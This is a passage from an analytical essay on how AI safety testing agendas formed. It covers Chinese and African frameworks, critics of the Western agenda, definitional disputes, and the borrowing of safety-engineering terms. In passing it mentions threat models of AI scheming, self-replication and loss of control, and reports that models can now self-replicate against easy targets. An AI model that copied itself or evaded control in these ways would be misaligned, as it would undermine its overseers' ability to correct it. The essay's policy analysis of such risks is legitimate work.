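This list is too similar to the Western ones to be an independent discovery. Any security agency might think of hacking, but including both "scheming" and self-replication suggests that the laboratory had read the same research. Concordia AI also takes part in international discussions of AI safety, where it could have picked up the ideas.

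China's official framework is harder to judge. Its warning about resources, copying and control resembles ARC Evals' threat model, but the idea could have come through diplomacy, since China had attended the Bletchley summit and signed its declaration. Even if Chinese officials borrowed the idea, they may have judged independently that it deserved attention. They had no obvious reason to please American philanthropists and could have left loss of control out. However, including a risk in a document is a smaller commitment than testing for it. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) noted that the Chinese AI Safety Network, which some people treated as China's counterpart to the Western institutes, appeared to have little government involvement.

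Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, argue that a test designed for one society, such as a Western one, may overlook ways a model could do severe harm in another. An AI failure in a country with fragile, interdependent infrastructure could do much more damage than the same failure in a country with good backups. They therefore treat a risk as a combination of a hazard, the people or systems exposed to it, and how vulnerable those are.

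The study's threshold for severe harm is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage equal to 5% of a country's GDP. The economic threshold in OpenAI's framework is hundreds of billions of dollars. For a country with a GDP of $20 billion, the study's economic threshold would be $1 billion. OpenAI's would be at least ten times the country's annual output, so losing a full year's output would not count as severe harm on economic grounds alone.

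On misalignment, where a model's aims differ from those its developers intended, Ireri and colleagues agree more with Western researchers. They think African conditions are more likely to expose failures that could happen anywhere than to create new kinds of misalignment. Their agreement is only weak independent support for the Western view, because they cite the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the work of METR, Apollo Research and the British institute. They also thank the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna for comments, and the British and Canadian governments supported one author's contribution. The changed threshold is better evidence of their own judgement, because they could not have taken it from a Western framework.

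Neither country's lists nor the African study treated severe AI risk as unimportant, but all of them addressed it after the American and British work was widely known. They show that people with other interests find the scenarios persuasive once they know them, but not that those people would have thought of the scenarios on their own.

### Did a small community set the agenda?

Critics challenged the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety while governments were still choosing it. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), published in *Science* that July, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, argued that this agenda was inadequate. They noted that Britain had just put £100 million into its taskforce. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions that use it.

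That November, Vice President Kamala Harris said that governments should address the full range of AI risks, to individuals as well as to humanity. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) acknowledged that many people had welcomed Harris's mention of current harms, but objected that the speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI".

In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined how the community behind that idea produces and spreads its knowledge, looking at career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They traced the community's roots to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to the study of existential risk. According to a summary of Ahmed's related talk from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, members have spread through companies, universities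 and policy organisations, which ensures their continued input into debates about AI.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study to warn that a close-knit group which relies on trust and reputation may come to think alike. It proposes that researchers publish their methods and evidence so that outsiders can challenge them. This would help with tests like RepliBench, but not with an official test whose scenarios are secret.

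There is good evidence that a fairly small and connected community had unusual access to governments. Four of the British taskforce's 11 partners were safety research groups, and Politico reported similar access in Washington. This access does not show that the community set the whole agenda, because governments had their own reasons to test for hacking and weapons.

The fear of losing control of AI is also older than the community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people. Philanthropic money helps explain why people turned this fear into tests in the 2020s, but not where the fear came from.

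Philanthropies funded both sides of the dispute. On the day of Harris's speech, the White House announced that ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest, including work on democracy, rights and workers. Showing that the safety agenda prevailed because of its donors would require comparing how much each side received and what each donor's money achieved.

The charge of displacement is harder to prove because it requires evidence that governments would have done more about present harms if they had done less about future ones. British ministers dropped bias from their testing institute's priorities in 2025, but diplomacy with Washington could explain that just as well as safety researchers' influence could. The EU budgeted less for outside work on sociotechnical risks than for loss of control, but it still budgeted for both. Hung and colleagues' counts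 don't support a simple account of displacement either, since American documents still discuss discrimination more than misaligned AI. But discussing a risk in a document takes little effort, and neither the counts nor the budgets show what governments would otherwise have done.

One reply to the critics is that the gravest harms deserve priority. Suppose an event would kill a million people and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, enough to justify a serious testing programme even if the event never happens. If the chance is one in ten million, the expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year. Nobody can reliably measure the probability of loss of control, so this argument alone can't settle the dispute. The argument also doesn't establish how to compare a small chance of mass death with an injustice that is sure to affect many people, which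 is a question about values.

The drafters of the EU code gave another reply, that existing law already covers discrimination. Whether it does depends on each country's laws and how well officials enforce them. The argument is stronger where victims can find out about an unfair decision and challenge it than where nobody can tell that a model influenced the decision. There, a test before release might prevent harm that the law would only compensate. AGORA can't settle this because it excludes most of the general laws in question.

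Defenders can also argue that later evidence supports some of the scenarios. They are right about hacking by agents, which has harmed real organisations, and partly right about self-replication, where models now succeed against easy laboratory targets. Experiments have also found that models have a large capacity to persuade. The evidence that models can help novices make biological weapons is much weaker, since the only laboratory trial found no clear benefit. Later evidence may justify continuing a test, but it doesn't show that officials in 2023 weighed the alternatives fairly when they chose it.

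Part of the dispute is over what "AI safety" means. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition under which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems counts as AI safety. A project to reduce bias in hiring software would therefore be safety research. They point out that the definition conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations describe their field.

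Others think a broad definition hides differences between the problems it covers. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes the investor Mike Solana, who called it absurd to treat the survival of civilisation and the diversity of AI-generated pictures as one subject. The problems do differ, and a specialist in one may know little about the other. But a government can test for each separately, so we can't tell from their differences how much money each should get.

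### Did "safety" lose its engineering meaning?

A separate criticism comes from people who compare AI with nuclear reactors and other dangerous machinery. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and safety organisations of taking over terms from safety engineering and weakening their meaning. Their examples include "red-teaming" and "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They worry most about the armed forces, where a loose standard could put unreliable AI into weapons or systems that advise commanders.

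Their account of the older approach starts with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr separated the technical question of how large a risk is from the public question of how much risk a society will accept. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should answer the first question and leave the second to representatives and regulators. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people per year.

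Such a limit combines how bad a harm is with how often people will accept it. Most company frameworks for AI describe a severe harm or a dangerous ability without giving an acceptable probability. Every company SaferAI graded in its review scored poorly on defining how much risk it would accept, which supports Khlaaf and Myers West on this point.

The difference between the two fields also affects what a test result means. A safety engineer asks whether a system will do its job without causing harm, while a tester of dangerous capabilities asks whether it could help someone cause a disaster. A weak model would easily pass the dangerous-capability test because it can't plan an attack, but its mistakes could make it unfit to run a power station. An official who treated that pass as a general certificate of safety would be making the kind of mistake that Khlaaf and Myers West fear the vocabulary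 will cause.

Defenders of the newer tests can reply that older methods usually start with a known machine and a known job. A general-purpose model may write poetry for one user and malware for another, and its developer can't list every use in advance. An engineer who measured the model's failure rate on one job wouldn't learn whether it can help build a virus. This is a good reason to add capability tests, but not to drop the older ones when someone puts a model into a weapon or a hospital.

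Khlaaf and Myers West also blame technologists for deciding how much risk the public must bear. This fairly described voluntary company frameworks, but it has become less complete as law has developed. California's legislature set its own definition of catastrophe, and the EU code's drafters received more than a thousand submissions over three rounds. Even so, both systems leave each company to propose its own thresholds, so technologists still largely make that decision.

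Determining whether the new vocabulary has lowered military standards would require comparing the failure rates that armed forces accepted before and after they adopted AI, for systems doing similar jobs. The accusation also treats companies that want to sell AI to the military and safety groups that warn against rapid deployment as parts of one movement. They share vocabulary and sometimes funding, but Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons shows that even a leading developer may resist the deployment that its vocabulary supposedly promotes.
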